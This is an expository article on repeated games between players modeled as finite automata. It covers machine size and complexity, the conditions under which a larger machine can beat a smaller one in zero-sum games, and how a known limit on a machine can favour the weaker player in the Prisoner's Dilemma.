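# Repeated games between players with limited computing power

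## Players as machines that act on each other

A repeated game models a lasting relationship. The same players face the same choice every round, and each sees what the others did in the last round before choosing again. Economists and computer scientists use repeated games wherever threats and promises matter. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, list fairness, reputation and trust among the subjects these games are used to study.

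People forget, and programs have limited memory and time, but the usual theory of repeated games lets a player follow any plan, however complicated. Since the 1980s, some game theorists have therefore modeled each player as a small computing device whose outputs are the other device's inputs. They ask how far a limit on the device restricts what one player can gain from another, and they have not settled on one answer. Some results show that extra computing power doesn't help unless one player has vastly more of it than the other. Others show that a weakness can help the player who has it, provided the opponent knows about it, or that limits allow cooperation that unlimited players could not sustain. Still others show that the difficulty lies in finding a good plan rather than in following one.

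### What players can get and what they can secure

Two small games are the usual test cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each either cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the opponent does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each.

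When the machines play forever, the players compare whole streams of payoffs. Much of the work on limited players ranks streams by their long-run average, the limit of the average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows without bound. Payoffs from any finite number of early rounds then don't affect the ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) note in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* that a player with this criterion prefers any finite run of zeros, followed by 2 in every later round, to 1 in every round. The main alternative is discounting, which multiplies each payoff by a factor a little below 1 for every round of delay, so early gains still count.

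A strategy fixes an action for every sequence of actions that the opponent might have taken so far. A best reply is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given strategy of the opponent, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. Constant defection by both sides is one of many equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The folk theorem applies to any weighted average of the four payoff pairs (3,3), (1,1), (4,0) and (0,4), with rational weights. If the average gives each player at least 1, some equilibrium yields exactly that pair of average payoffs.

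Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives the construction for these payoffs. The players repeat a fixed cycle of outcomes in which each outcome appears as often as its weight requires, and any departure from the cycle triggers defection forever. The threshold is 1 because a player can earn no more than 1 against constant defection, and can always earn at least 1 by defecting. Suppose the cycle has two rounds, mutual cooperation and then a lone defection by the first player. The first player averages 3.5 and the second 1.5. The second player still does better by staying in the cycle, since leaving it would bring only 1 in every later round. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes.

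In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player must settle on one side and the second foresees which, the second shows the opposite side and the first gets −1. This is the pure security level, the payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action that the opponent foresees. A player who tosses the coin instead gets 0 on average whatever the opponent does, and no method guarantees more, since the opponent can toss a coin too. So 0 is the value of the game, the average payoff a player can guarantee by randomising well. The gap between 0 and −1 is the amount a player can lose by being predictable. Limits on computing power may cause this loss, because a device with few parts is easier to predict than a coin toss.

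What a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, matters in other games too. The worst an opponent can inflict on a player sets the lower limit on that player's payoffs in the folk theorem. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* takes up zero-sum games early because they show which punishments are effective. Neyman and Okada (2009), in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, add that once theorists know what limited players can guarantee, and with which strategies, versions of the folk theorem follow fairly directly.

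### Strategies as machines

The number of strategies, or complete plans of play, grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts them for a Prisoner's Dilemma of n rounds. A player may have to act after any of 2ⁿ − 1 histories of the opponent's play and has two actions to choose from each time, so there are 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1) strategies. That is 128 for three rounds and more than two billion for five. Neyman remarks that for a hundred rounds, the number would have more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

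The complaint that this asks too much of anybody goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued from the 1950s on that economics should study how people decide and not only what would be best for them. In 1981, Robert Aumann suggested trying this idea in repeated games, with the players modeled as finite automata, the simplest theoretical model of a computer. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) recounts that Neyman and Rubinstein then independently carried out the first two studies. Neyman limited the size of each player's automaton. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) let players choose an automaton of any size but assumed that they preferred a smaller one whenever it earned as much.

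A finite automaton, or machine for short, has four parts:

1. a finite set of states;
2. a starting state;
3. an action for each state;
4. a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the opponent's latest action.

In round 1, the machine takes the action assigned to its starting state. The opponent's action then determines the machine's next state according to the transition rule, and that state determines its action in round 2. The size of a machine is its number of states, and the size of a strategy is the size of the smallest machine that carries it out.

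Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's last move, has size 2, with states c and d. It starts in c, cooperates in c and defects in d. It goes to c after the opponent plays C and to d after the opponent plays D. The "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever, also has size 2. It differs from tit-for-tat in only one transition: when it is in d and the opponent plays C, it stays in d.

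Limiting the number of states a machine can have greatly reduces the number of strategies available to a player. In a game with two actions, one-state machines give a player two strategies, always playing one action or always playing the other. Machines with at most two states give 26 strategies, however long the game lasts. The 24 new ones come from multiplying the two ways to assign different actions to the two states, the three ways to draw the arrows from the starting state so that at least one leads to the other state, and the four ways to draw the arrows from that other state.

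Such a machine is deterministic. A player who wants to be unpredictable uses a mixed strategy, which here means choosing a machine at random before play starts and then letting it run.

### Two machines, one system

Once both players have picked their machines, they make no further decisions. The machines' current states determine both actions, and the states and actions together determine the next states. The two machines therefore behave like one larger machine whose states are pairs of states. If the first machine has m states and the second has n, there are only m × n pairs, so some pair must recur within m × n + 1 rounds. From then on, play repeats in a cycle of at most m × n rounds, and each player's long-run average payoff is the average over one cycle.

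Tit-for-tat against a three-state machine that repeats C, C, D regardless of what the opponent does shows this at work.

| Round | State and action of tit-for-tat | State and action of the three-state machine | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, cooperates | 1, cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | c, cooperates | 2, cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | c, cooperates | 3, defects | 0, 4 |
| 4 | d, defects | 1, cooperates | 4, 0 |
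| 5 | c, cooperates | 2, cooperates | 3, 3 |

In round 5 the machines are in the same pair of states as in round 2, so rounds 2, 3 and 4 repeat forever. Round 1 happens only once, so it does not affect the average payoff. Over the cycle, tit-for-tat gets 3 + 0 + 4 and its opponent gets 3 + 4 + 0, an average of 7/3 per round for each. The cycle uses three of the six possible pairs of states.

Neither player's machine is a best reply to the other's. The player with tit-for-tat could switch to constant defection and collect 4, 4 and 1 in each cycle, an average of 3, because the three-state machine never reacts to the opponent's moves. The player with the three-state machine could also average 3 by always cooperating, because tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation. Yet 7/3 each can be an equilibrium payoff if both players use larger machines, with four states. Three of the states take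 the player through the cycle. If the opponent ever deviates, the machine moves to the fourth state and defects forever.

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, uses machines of this form to prove the folk theorem for players who must use finite machines of any size they like. A cycle of K rounds takes K + 1 states. Requiring machines to be finite therefore does not reduce the payoffs players can reach. A limit matters only when it caps the number of states or gives players a reason to use fewer.

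Two machines can also produce behaviour that neither could produce alone. A machine that receives no input, or always the same input, must eventually repeat a pattern no longer than its number of states. Interaction can break this bound, as an example in Rubinstein's book shows. The first machine has four states. It cooperates until the opponent defects, defects for three rounds, and then starts again. The second has two states. It cooperates until the opponent cooperates, then defects until the opponent defects. Together they immediately enter a five-round cycle, with average payoffs of 12/5 to the first player and 8/5 to the second, in which the four-state machine plays C, C, D, D, D. In *The complexity of interacting automata*, Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016) prove more generally that two interacting machines of m states each can generate a large share of all the sequences with periods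 up to the order of m log m, whereas a machine in isolation cannot exceed period m.

In matching pennies, a player is in danger if the opponent can work out their machine in advance. Given any machine, the opponent can build a second one with the same states and starting state that moves between states in step with the original and, in each state, plays the action that beats the original's. This second machine wins every round. Any machine, whatever its size, therefore earns −1, the pure security level, against some opponent no larger than itself. Players can protect themselves only by keeping the opponent uncertain about which machine they are running.

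How much protection this gives depends on the sizes of the two players' machines. Suppose the first player is limited to one-state machines and picks "always heads" or "always tails" with equal probability. A second player who also has only one state can do no better than guess, so the first player gets the value of the game, 0. A second player with two states can show the opposite of whatever the first player showed last, which wins every round from the second on and brings the first player's average down to −1. One extra state is decisive here because the machines are tiny. With large machines, the second player needs exponentially more states than the first to gain a decisive advantage.

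### What the number of states counts

Size can be defined without a diagram, using continuation strategies. The continuation strategy after a given history of play is what the original strategy prescribes from then on, for everything the opponent might still do. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, the continuation strategy of a tit-for-tat player is to play tit-for-tat from the beginning. It is the same after a history in which the opponent defected early on and cooperated in the latest round. Infinitely many histories are possible, but they fall into just two classes under tit-for-tat, according to the opponent's last action.

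The smallest machine that plays a strategy has as many states as the strategy has different continuation strategies. Neyman states this as a proposition. In *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Stanford (1988) define the complexity of a strategy as the number of distinct strategies it induces after all possible histories, then observe that the smallest machine has exactly that many states.

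If two histories bring a machine into the same state, it must behave the same way from then on, so histories that require different continuations need different states. A machine therefore needs at least as many states as the strategy has distinct continuations. That number is also enough, because one can build a machine whose states are the continuation strategies. It starts in the full strategy, plays the first action of the current continuation, and moves to the continuation that remains after the opponent's reply.

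A machine's size is therefore the number of kinds of past history that a player can tell apart when choosing how to play. The strategy that punishes a defection with three rounds of D and then forgives needs four states, one for cooperating and one for each number of punishment rounds left (three, two or one). A strategy that ignores the opponent's first defection and defects forever after the second needs three states, for no defections so far, one, and two or more. A machine with 1,000 states can carry about 10 bits of memory from one round to the next, and each doubling of the states adds one bit.

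Some strategies require infinitely many distinctions, so no finite machine can play them. Rubinstein's book gives the example of playing C, D, then C, D, D, then C, D, D, D, and so on, with one more defection each time, whatever the opponent does. The plan is easy to describe, but the player must count without limit to follow it. A machine's size measures how much a player has to keep track of during play, not how hard the rule is to state or how complicated the transition rule is. Rubinstein called the measure "very naive" when he introduced it into his model, and thought that other measures might take transitions into account.

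Theorists have put limits on other resources too:

- Recall is the number of most recent rounds on which a strategy may depend. The three-state strategy above, which remembers one old defection indefinitely, has no finite recall.
- Strategic entropy is the most uncertainty, in bits, that a player's mixed strategy can create about the course of play; the 26 machines of up to two states can create at most 4.7 bits, however long the game.
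- Running time is the number of computing steps that a program may take before it has to act.
- Message capacity is the amount of information that one party can send another in a round.

### Carrying out a strategy and choosing one

All these limits apply to carrying out a strategy, not to choosing one. Ben-Porath explicitly distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and his model covers only the first. He suggests that the players could have unbounded abilities but use bounded devices, such as computers, to implement their strategies. Rubinstein makes the same reservation, as his model counts the effort of operating a rule of behaviour but not the effort of working out the best rule. Neyman considers it a merit of his model that players still strictly maximise their payoffs and merely have fewer strategies to choose from.

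Oddly, a player too limited to count past three can still survey all the machines available to both sides and pick an optimal one. Rubinstein concedes in his book that when players also care about the size of their machines, the choice is in a sense harder than in the ordinary theory, because they must weigh a rule's complexity as well as its payoff. He does not find this peculiar, because he argues that people often make elaborate calculations about how to instruct agents with limited abilities, and that those agents may be their own later selves.

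The defence is convincing for a firm that spends months on a trading program that must then run on modest hardware. It is weaker where the machine represents a person's own thinking, as in Rubinstein's later survey, which describes the machine as an abstract picture of the mental process that leads to an action. In that case the same mind chooses the strategy and carries it out, so we need a reason why only one of these tasks should be hard.

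Playing a best reply to a machine can take less computing power than finding one. Rubinstein's book shows that when payoffs are discounted, any finite machine has a best reply with no more states than the machine itself, because the reply only has to follow the opponent's machine from state to state and take the right action in each. But Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that there may be no finite machine that can carry out the search for a best reply. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, can always find a best reply to a finite machine. Nachbar and Zame showed that the gap between playing a best reply and finding one remains if the players themselves are Turing machines, able to use any strategy that a computer program can express.

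## The view that a larger machine wins only if it is exponentially larger

In matching pennies, a player with two states can beat any player with one. But Ben-Porath proved that when both machines are large, the player with more states gains almost nothing unless its machine is exponentially larger.

Call the weaker player's limit n and the stronger player's limit m, with m at least as large as n. Both players know both limits, and both may pick their machines at random. Ben-Porath's two theorems, which go back to a master's thesis that Neyman supervised in the 1980s, concern zero-sum games of this kind:

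1. Suppose m grows more slowly than exponentially in n, so that (ln m)/n tends to 0. The average payoff that the weaker player can guarantee then tends to the value of the game.
2. Suppose m is at least n times the number of n-state machines. The weaker player then gets only the pure security level.

The first theorem covers every polynomial, so a stronger player with n² states, or even n¹⁰⁰, has no lasting advantage once n is large enough. In matching pennies, the weaker player's payoff is close to 0 under the first theorem and −1 under the second.

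In some games these two numbers are equal, so size makes no difference to what a player can guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 with or without randomising, against an opponent of any size. Size matters in games where a player needs to be unpredictable.

### How a random cycle protects the weaker player

In matching pennies, the weaker player defends itself by tossing a coin n times before play starts and building a machine that repeats the results forever. The machine has one state for each toss and moves from each state to the next whatever the opponent does. In other zero-sum games, the player draws each entry of the sequence from its optimal mixed action for a single round.

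This defence fails if an opponent who has seen the sequence once can remember it and so predict everything that follows. But a thousand coin tosses hold 1,000 bits, and a machine with a million states carries only about 20 bits from one round to the next.

To turn this into a proof, we divide the play into blocks of n rounds. The stronger player's machine starts each block in one of its m states, and its actions during the block depend only on that state and the tosses it sees along the way. If we fix the starting state, the machine can win only by luck, because each toss is fair whatever came before it in the block. Neyman bounds this luck with Azuma's inequality, a standard limit on how far a fair game can drift from its average. With payoffs of plus or minus 1, the chance of winning an average of at least ε per round over n rounds is at most exp(−ε²n/2).

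After the first block, however, the machine's state depends on the tosses, because the machine has already played against the whole sequence. It may have ended up in the state that does best against that sequence. But it can do well only if at least one of its m states does well against the sequence, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the m separate chances, m × exp(−ε²n/2).

If n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the chance that a given starting state wins 0.2 per round over a block is at most exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion. The chance that at least one of a million starting states does so is at most about 0.2%. This holds for every block, so the stronger player's long-run average can be at most slightly more than 0.2, even though its machine is a thousand times the size of the weaker one.

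The best choice of ε reduces the bound to the square root of (2 ln m)/n. When n is 1,000, the bound is about 0.17 for a million states and 0.24 for a trillion, so squaring the number of states multiplies it by only about 1.4. If n rises to 100,000 and m to n², or ten billion, the bound falls to about 0.02. To keep a fixed advantage as n grows, the stronger player must increase ln m in proportion to n, so m must grow exponentially.

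Neyman's version of the theorem covers games of any fixed length, so the defence doesn't need endless play. He also points out that the stronger player's plan may change with the date, as if the machine had a clock that didn't count towards its size, provided that the plan has at most m possible continuations on any given date.

The stronger player can use the same defence, so neither side can do much better than the value. Neyman shows that a player with far more than n log n states doesn't even need to randomize, because some fixed cycle of actions secures nearly the value against every n-state opponent. Such a cycle exists because there are few enough n-state machines for one long sequence to work against all of them.

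### How a large enough machine wins

The second theorem relies on a machine large enough to handle every possible opponent. For any single machine, a player can build a copy with the same states that wins every round against it. Ben-Porath's winning machine starts as such a copy of the first machine on a list of all n-state machines. Each state of the copy has a prediction of the opponent's next action and plays the best reply to it. As long as the predictions are correct, the stronger player wins every round, even if the opponent is not the first machine on the list.

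If a prediction fails, the stronger player can rule out the first machine. The winning machine then moves to a shadow of a later machine on the list that would have made exactly the moves seen so far, entering at the state that machine would now be in. The designer can set all these transitions in advance by going down the list and working out when each machine would first break a prediction. Each machine on the list needs at most one shadow of n states. Each failed prediction rules out at least one machine, so only finitely many predictions can fail, and a finite number of lost rounds doesn't affect a long-run average.

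This strategy involves no randomness. One fixed machine beats all n-state opponents, and the stronger player could publish its design without losing anything.

For n = 1 there are two strategies to shadow, so two states are enough, as in the earlier example. For n = 2 there are 26 strategies, and 52 states are enough. For n = 1,000, Ben-Porath's count of machines is the product of 1,000 possible starting states, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the actions and 1,000²⁰⁰⁰ ways to draw the arrows. Each shadow has 1,000 states, so the total is about 10⁶³⁰⁷ states. Many of the machines counted are the same machine with its states renamed, but removing these duplicates still leaves a number with thousands of digits.

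Neyman reduced the size by having the stronger player guess only what the opponent does while losing, which is all it needs to know to keep winning. An n-state machine that loses every round receives inputs that depend only on its own moves, so it must return to an earlier state within n rounds and then repeat itself. A list of n moves and the point where the list loops back therefore describe everything the machine does while losing. If the weaker player has A actions, there are at most n × Aⁿ such combinations.

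Neyman's stronger player uses a machine with K × n × Aⁿ blocks of n states, and each block holds a random guess of this kind. The machine plays the best replies to the current block's guess and moves to the next block when a prediction fails. Each guess is right with a probability of at least 1/(n × Aⁿ), so the chance that all of them fail is about e⁻ᴷ, which is below 1% for K = 5. The machine has K × n² × Aⁿ states in total. In matching pennies with n = 1,000, that is K × 10³⁰⁷ states, smaller than Ben-Porath's number by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰⁰.

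Unlike Ben-Porath's machine, Neyman's wins only with high probability. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) showed that a single fixed machine of nearly the same size can win for certain in matching pennies, also called odds and evens. A machine "beats" another if it wins all but finitely many rounds. Makarov also describes an opponent only by its behaviour while losing, which leaves at most n × 2ⁿ⁺¹ patterns of n states. He puts many copies of each pattern into one large ring, in random order, and the machine moves to the next pattern after every lost round. A random arrangement has a positive chance of beating all n-state machines at once, so at least one arrangement does. The resulting machine has 2ⁿ states times a polynomial in n.

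Makarov also proved that no machine can beat every n-state opponent with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states. Some opponents cycle through all n of their states as long as they keep losing. These cycles have about 2ⁿ/n essentially different patterns of heads and tails, and a machine that beats all these opponents needs a separate loop of at least n states for each pattern.

| Result for matching pennies | Number of states | With n = 1,000 |
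|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath's fixed machine | n²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ | 10⁶³⁰⁷ |
| Neyman's random machine | K × n² × 2ⁿ | K × 10³⁰⁷ |
| Makarov's fixed machine | 2ⁿ × a polynomial in n | less than 10³¹⁶ |
| Minimum for a fixed machine that beats all others | about 2ⁿ | 10³⁰¹ |

The stronger player needs nearly all of this size because it does not know which machine the opponent has. If it knows everything about the opponent's machine except the starting state, n² states are enough, and Makarov's calculations for n from 1 to 4 suggest that n states may be enough. He conjectures that his bound carries over to all zero-sum games, with the 2 replaced by the number of actions available to the player with fewer actions. He believes that nearly the same proof works but wanted to check it for pitfalls.

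### Between the two theorems

The defence works when ln m is small compared with n, and the attack works once m exceeds 2ⁿ by a modest factor. Neither result covers a stronger player with, say, 2ⁿᐟ² states. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that if m grows like 2ᴿⁿ for some fixed R, the weaker player's payoff tends to a limit, and that this limit falls smoothly as R rises, except possibly at one critical value of R.

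*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) established how large the stronger player's machine size m must be, relative to the weaker player's size n, to hold the weaker player to the pure security level in a zero-sum game, whatever the payoffs. The threshold is on the order of the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions, raised to the power n. If the weaker player has ten actions and the stronger has two, the threshold is on the order of 2ⁿ rather than 10ⁿ, because the stronger player can guess a sequence of its own replies instead of the opponent's moves.

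The payoff changes gradually near this threshold. In matching pennies, a stronger player with 1.999ⁿ states holds the weaker one to a payoff slightly above −1. Neyman and Spencer's machine keeps a guess that is wrong in a small share of rounds. Each guess is therefore close enough to many possible sequences, so the machine needs to store exponentially fewer guesses than if they had to be exactly right.

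For smaller m, theorists have a complete answer only if the weaker player ignores the opponent's moves, as in the random-cycle defence. Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives a formula for any zero-sum game. The stronger player has to summarise a random sequence of n tosses in Rn bits, which is the problem of compressing a file when some errors are acceptable. Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, works out the formula for matching pennies. The share δ of rounds that the stronger player predicts wrongly is the smaller solution of

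H(δ) = 1 − R, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

H(δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that comes up heads with probability δ. The weaker player's average payoff is 2δ − 1. The formula is exact only in the limit, but for n = 1,000 it gives roughly these figures:

| R | Stronger player's states | Wrong predictions | Weaker player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10⁶ | 42% | −0.17 |
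| 0.1 | 10³⁰ | 32% | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 11% | −0.78 |
| 0.9 | 10²⁷¹ | 1.3% | −0.97 |
| 1 | 10³⁰¹ | 0% | −1 |

The first row agrees with the bound of 0.17 from the coin-tossing argument, so that bound is nearly tight against a machine of this size. A weaker player who watches the opponent can ignore what they see, so in the general game they can get at least the payoffs in the last column. How much more they can get was still an open problem when Neyman and Spencer wrote in 2008.

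### How many rounds the advantage takes

All of these results concern the average over endless play, and the number of rounds before the stronger player starts winning varies enormously. Against an opponent who repeats a cycle of up to n moves, Peretz built a fixed machine that reaches the payoffs in the table and settles into its final loop after about 4n rounds. Neyman's guessing machine has to work against every n-state opponent, and his proof allows it about K² × n³ × 2ⁿ rounds, which is at least 10³¹⁰ for n = 1,000.

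Suppose instead that the stronger player has no limit, and the game lasts T rounds. The weaker player is safe for the first n rounds, when its moves can all be fresh coin tosses. After that, the random cycle no longer protects it, because the opponent remembers the whole cycle. A better-designed machine could stay unpredictable for longer by using the opponent's moves to jump among its states. Neyman conjectured that the weaker player secures nearly the value if T is much smaller than about n log n, but only the pure security level if T is much larger.

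Neyman and Okada (1999) introduced the tool used to prove the second half of the conjecture in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*. The main step, explained in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000), is to count the strategies. A player who picks at random from a limited number of strategies can create only a limited amount of uncertainty, which for n-state machines is at most a constant times n log n bits. In a game much longer than n log n rounds, this is almost nothing per round, so the unlimited player predicts nearly every move.

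For example, in matching pennies with n = 1,000, the weaker player has fewer than 10³⁷³⁷ different strategies, by a count that Gossner and colleagues give. A random choice among them therefore contains at most about 12,400 bits. In a round where the opponent has h bits of uncertainty about the weaker player's next move, the weaker player's expected payoff is at most h − 1. The average payoff over T rounds is therefore at most −1 + 12,400/T, which is −0.88 for 100,000 rounds and −0.99 for a million.

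*Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) uses zero-sum results of this kind to study equilibrium payoffs in other games between a limited player and an unlimited one.

The first half of the conjecture, that the weaker player is safe in games much shorter than n log n rounds, was still unproved in 2008, according to Neyman and Spencer. Gossner and colleagues came close to it in 2016 by adding a third party whose moves don't affect the payoffs but give the limited player a repeating signal with a period of order log n. With this signal, the limited player can stay nearly unpredictable for about n log n rounds. In the original problem, the only signal comes from the opponent, who has no reason to help.

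### A third player

With three players, an advantage in size far smaller than exponential can matter. Neyman gives a game in which players 1 and 2 want to hold down player 3's payoff. They can push it no lower than 5 if they randomise independently, but they can bring it down to 4 if they can coordinate their random moves without player 3 noticing.

Machines of unequal size make this coordination possible. One punisher plays a random cycle. The other has a machine large enough to store the cycle and matches its moves to it, while player 3's machine is too small to store it. The larger punisher's size must grow faster than any power of player 3's size, but it can still be far below exponential, because the cycle only has to be longer than player 3's memory, which is the logarithm of the size of player 3's machine.

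A team of two can also resist much larger opponents than a single player can. Gossner and colleagues studied two machines of n states each, chosen together at random, against a third player who tries to predict them. The third player gains nothing from a larger machine while the logarithm of its size is small compared with n log n. Against a single machine of n states, the corresponding threshold is n. The team does better because two interacting machines can produce longer sequences than one.

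### What the theorems take for granted

The defence works only if the weaker player draws its sequence at random before play and keeps the result secret. The stronger player may know how the sequence is drawn, but if it learns the sequence itself, it can win every round with n states. The model counts the states that store the 1,000 coin tosses but not the tosses themselves. The machines can't, however, toss coins during play. Neyman notes that if they could, the zero-sum theory would become trivial, because a one-state machine that tosses a fresh coin every round would secure the value against any opponent.

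The players also observe each other's moves perfectly. This matters for the attack because Ben-Porath's winning machine rejects a hypothesis as soon as one move contradicts it, so a single misread move could make it reject the right one. The random cycle ignores the opponent's moves, so misreading them does not affect it.

Very long play likewise matters mainly for the attack. However many rounds the attacker loses while searching for the opponent's machine, its long-run average is unaffected. With discounting, those early losses would count, and real relationships don't last 10³¹⁰ rounds. The defence works from the first block and gives useful guarantees for machines of ordinary size. For practical purposes, the first theorem is therefore much more informative than the second, which mostly shows that the first can't be extended to machines of every size.

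The exact measure of size matters less. Ben-Porath extended the first theorem to other measures of complexity that stay within a certain distance of the number of states, and Lehrer proved a similar result for players with limited recall. It also matters little whether the number of states is capped or penalized. Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, penalized both players in proportion to the size of their machines. As the penalty goes to zero, the payoff again approaches the value of the one-round game.

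Kalai and Stanford's 1988 results seem to clash with the second theorem. They studied discounted games and subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies remain best replies to each other after every history. They showed that finite machines can approximate any such equilibrium. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) restates the theorem to say that, for any chosen ε, some finite machines give each player a payoff within ε of the original and let nobody gain more than ε by deviating. Kalai and Stanford also found that in typical two-player games, both players use equally complex strategies in any equilibrium that is robust in their sense. Taken at face value, this would mean that a player never gains from a larger machine, even an exponentially larger one.

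Ben-Porath traces the difference to randomisation. Kalai and Stanford's players each choose one machine and can't pick it at random. Matching pennies then has no equilibrium, because a player whose machine loses every round to the opponent's reply would want to switch. Kalai and Stanford's theorem describes equilibria without randomisation, which zero-sum games typically lack.

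## The view that a known limit can favour the weaker player

In a zero-sum game, being limited to a small machine at best does a player no harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection hurts both players, a player can benefit from being limited if the opponent is clever enough to notice the limit and respond to it. Gilboa and Samet called this "the tyranny of the weak" in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), which they had circulated in 1987 with the subtitle "the strength of weakness".

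In their model, one player can use any strategy and the other must use a connected finite machine. A machine is connected if some sequence of the opponent's moves can take it from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat is connected, but grim is not, because it never leaves the state in which it defects.

Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is a best reply to every connected machine. Roughly, the unlimited player experiments until it has learned how the machine behaves, then replies optimally. It must still test occasionally, since a machine that seems always to defect might start cooperating after the right sequence of moves. But the tests can become so rare that they don't affect its long-run average payoff.

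The limited player can exploit this. It knows how the opponent will end up playing against each connected machine, so it can choose the machine whose best reply suits it most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, three states are enough:

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | defects | 1 | 2 |
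| 3 | defects | 2 | 3 |

An opponent who always cooperates alternates between 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, while the machine averages 3.5. If the opponent defects whenever the machine cooperates, it gets 4 but must then cooperate twice, getting 0 each time, before the machine cooperates again. This averages 4/3. Constant defection averages 1. In the long run, every other way of playing is a mixture of these cycles, so the opponent's best reply is to always cooperate.

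With two unlimited players, the folk theorem allows this split, the reverse split and many others, and either player could hold out for the larger share. Here only the stronger player can adapt, so that player accepts the smaller share.

The argument depends on the unlimited player using its dominant strategy. If the unlimited player could vow to defect forever after the machine's first defection, a limited player who believed the vow would cooperate throughout, and both would get 3 per round. But carrying out the vow against the three-state machine would give the unlimited player 1 per round instead of 1.5, so it would need a way to bind itself to act against its own interest, which the ability to compute any best reply doesn't provide.

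### Why the machine must be connected

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, use "vengeful" strategies, which may punish a player forever for one early move, to explain why connectedness is needed. For example, two machines might both cooperate in the first round. The first then cooperates forever if the opponent opened with C and defects forever if the opponent opened with D. The second does the reverse. An opponent that chooses the right opening can defect from then on and average 4, but after the wrong opening it can average at most 1. No opening is right against both machines, so no strategy is dominant.

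Fortnow and Whang extend the theorem to all finite machines by weakening dominance. They allow the unlimited player a "grace period", a finite number of opening rounds to learn about the machine. After that, its strategy only has to do as well as any other strategy that would have made the same opening moves. The unlimited player uses the grace period to steer the machine into a group of states that it can't leave. Within that group the machine is connected, so Gilboa and Samet's method works.

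A machine meant for blackmail should forgive. If the three-state machine punished forever, an opponent who defected once to see what would happen would have no reason to cooperate again, and both players would be stuck with a payoff of 1. Fortnow and Whang also show that learning a machine can take a number of rounds exponential in its size, so the owner of a complicated machine may wait a very long time for the opponent to give in.

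The weaker player loses this advantage in zero-sum games. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can drive any finite machine, connected or not, down to its pure security level. A machine in a given state takes a known action, and an opponent who foresees it can hold the machine to that level in the same round. This works in every state, so no early mistake can spoil it. The limited player also has no way to reward or punish its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it can do both, because cooperating lets the opponent get up to 4 and defecting allows at most 1. In matching pennies, an opponent who foresees the next move gets 1 either way.

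Predictability can therefore help and hurt a player in the same game. When players must randomize to protect themselves, an unlimited opponent can punish a small machine more harshly than another unlimited player.

### Choosing the best machine to commit to

A machine that can't change during play works like a binding announcement. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which the leader makes the announcement and the follower replies to it. Leading is generally an advantage. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that when a leader can commit to a mixed strategy, the leader's set of possible payoffs is at least as high as the set available in Nash equilibrium.

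In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, commitment does not help the leader. The follower defects whatever the leader announces, so the leader can get no more than 1. Commitment helps in the repeated game because the leader can commit to a rule that reacts to the follower. Michael Kearns and co-authors likewise found that in many finitely repeated games a leader who commits to an adaptive algorithm does much better than one who commits for a single round.

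Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, compute the best machine for a leader when the follower also plays a machine. They reduce the problem to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can find the answer by hand. The follower can always get 1 by defecting, so the leader must choose a mix of outcomes that gives the follower at least 1. The best mix is one round of mutual cooperation for every two rounds in which only the leader defects. It gives the follower (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 and the leader (3 + 4 + 4)/3 = 11/3, or about 3.67. To make the follower strictly prefer to comply, the leader must accept slightly less.

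Zuo and Tang also consider a leader who can record more of the history than the follower can. They show that this leader can work out the follower's machine by brute force and exploit the follower, rather than being blackmailed by the simpler machine as one might expect. The advantage therefore goes to the player whose machine is fixed first. A small machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for this advantage, but it helps by making it believable that the player won't change.

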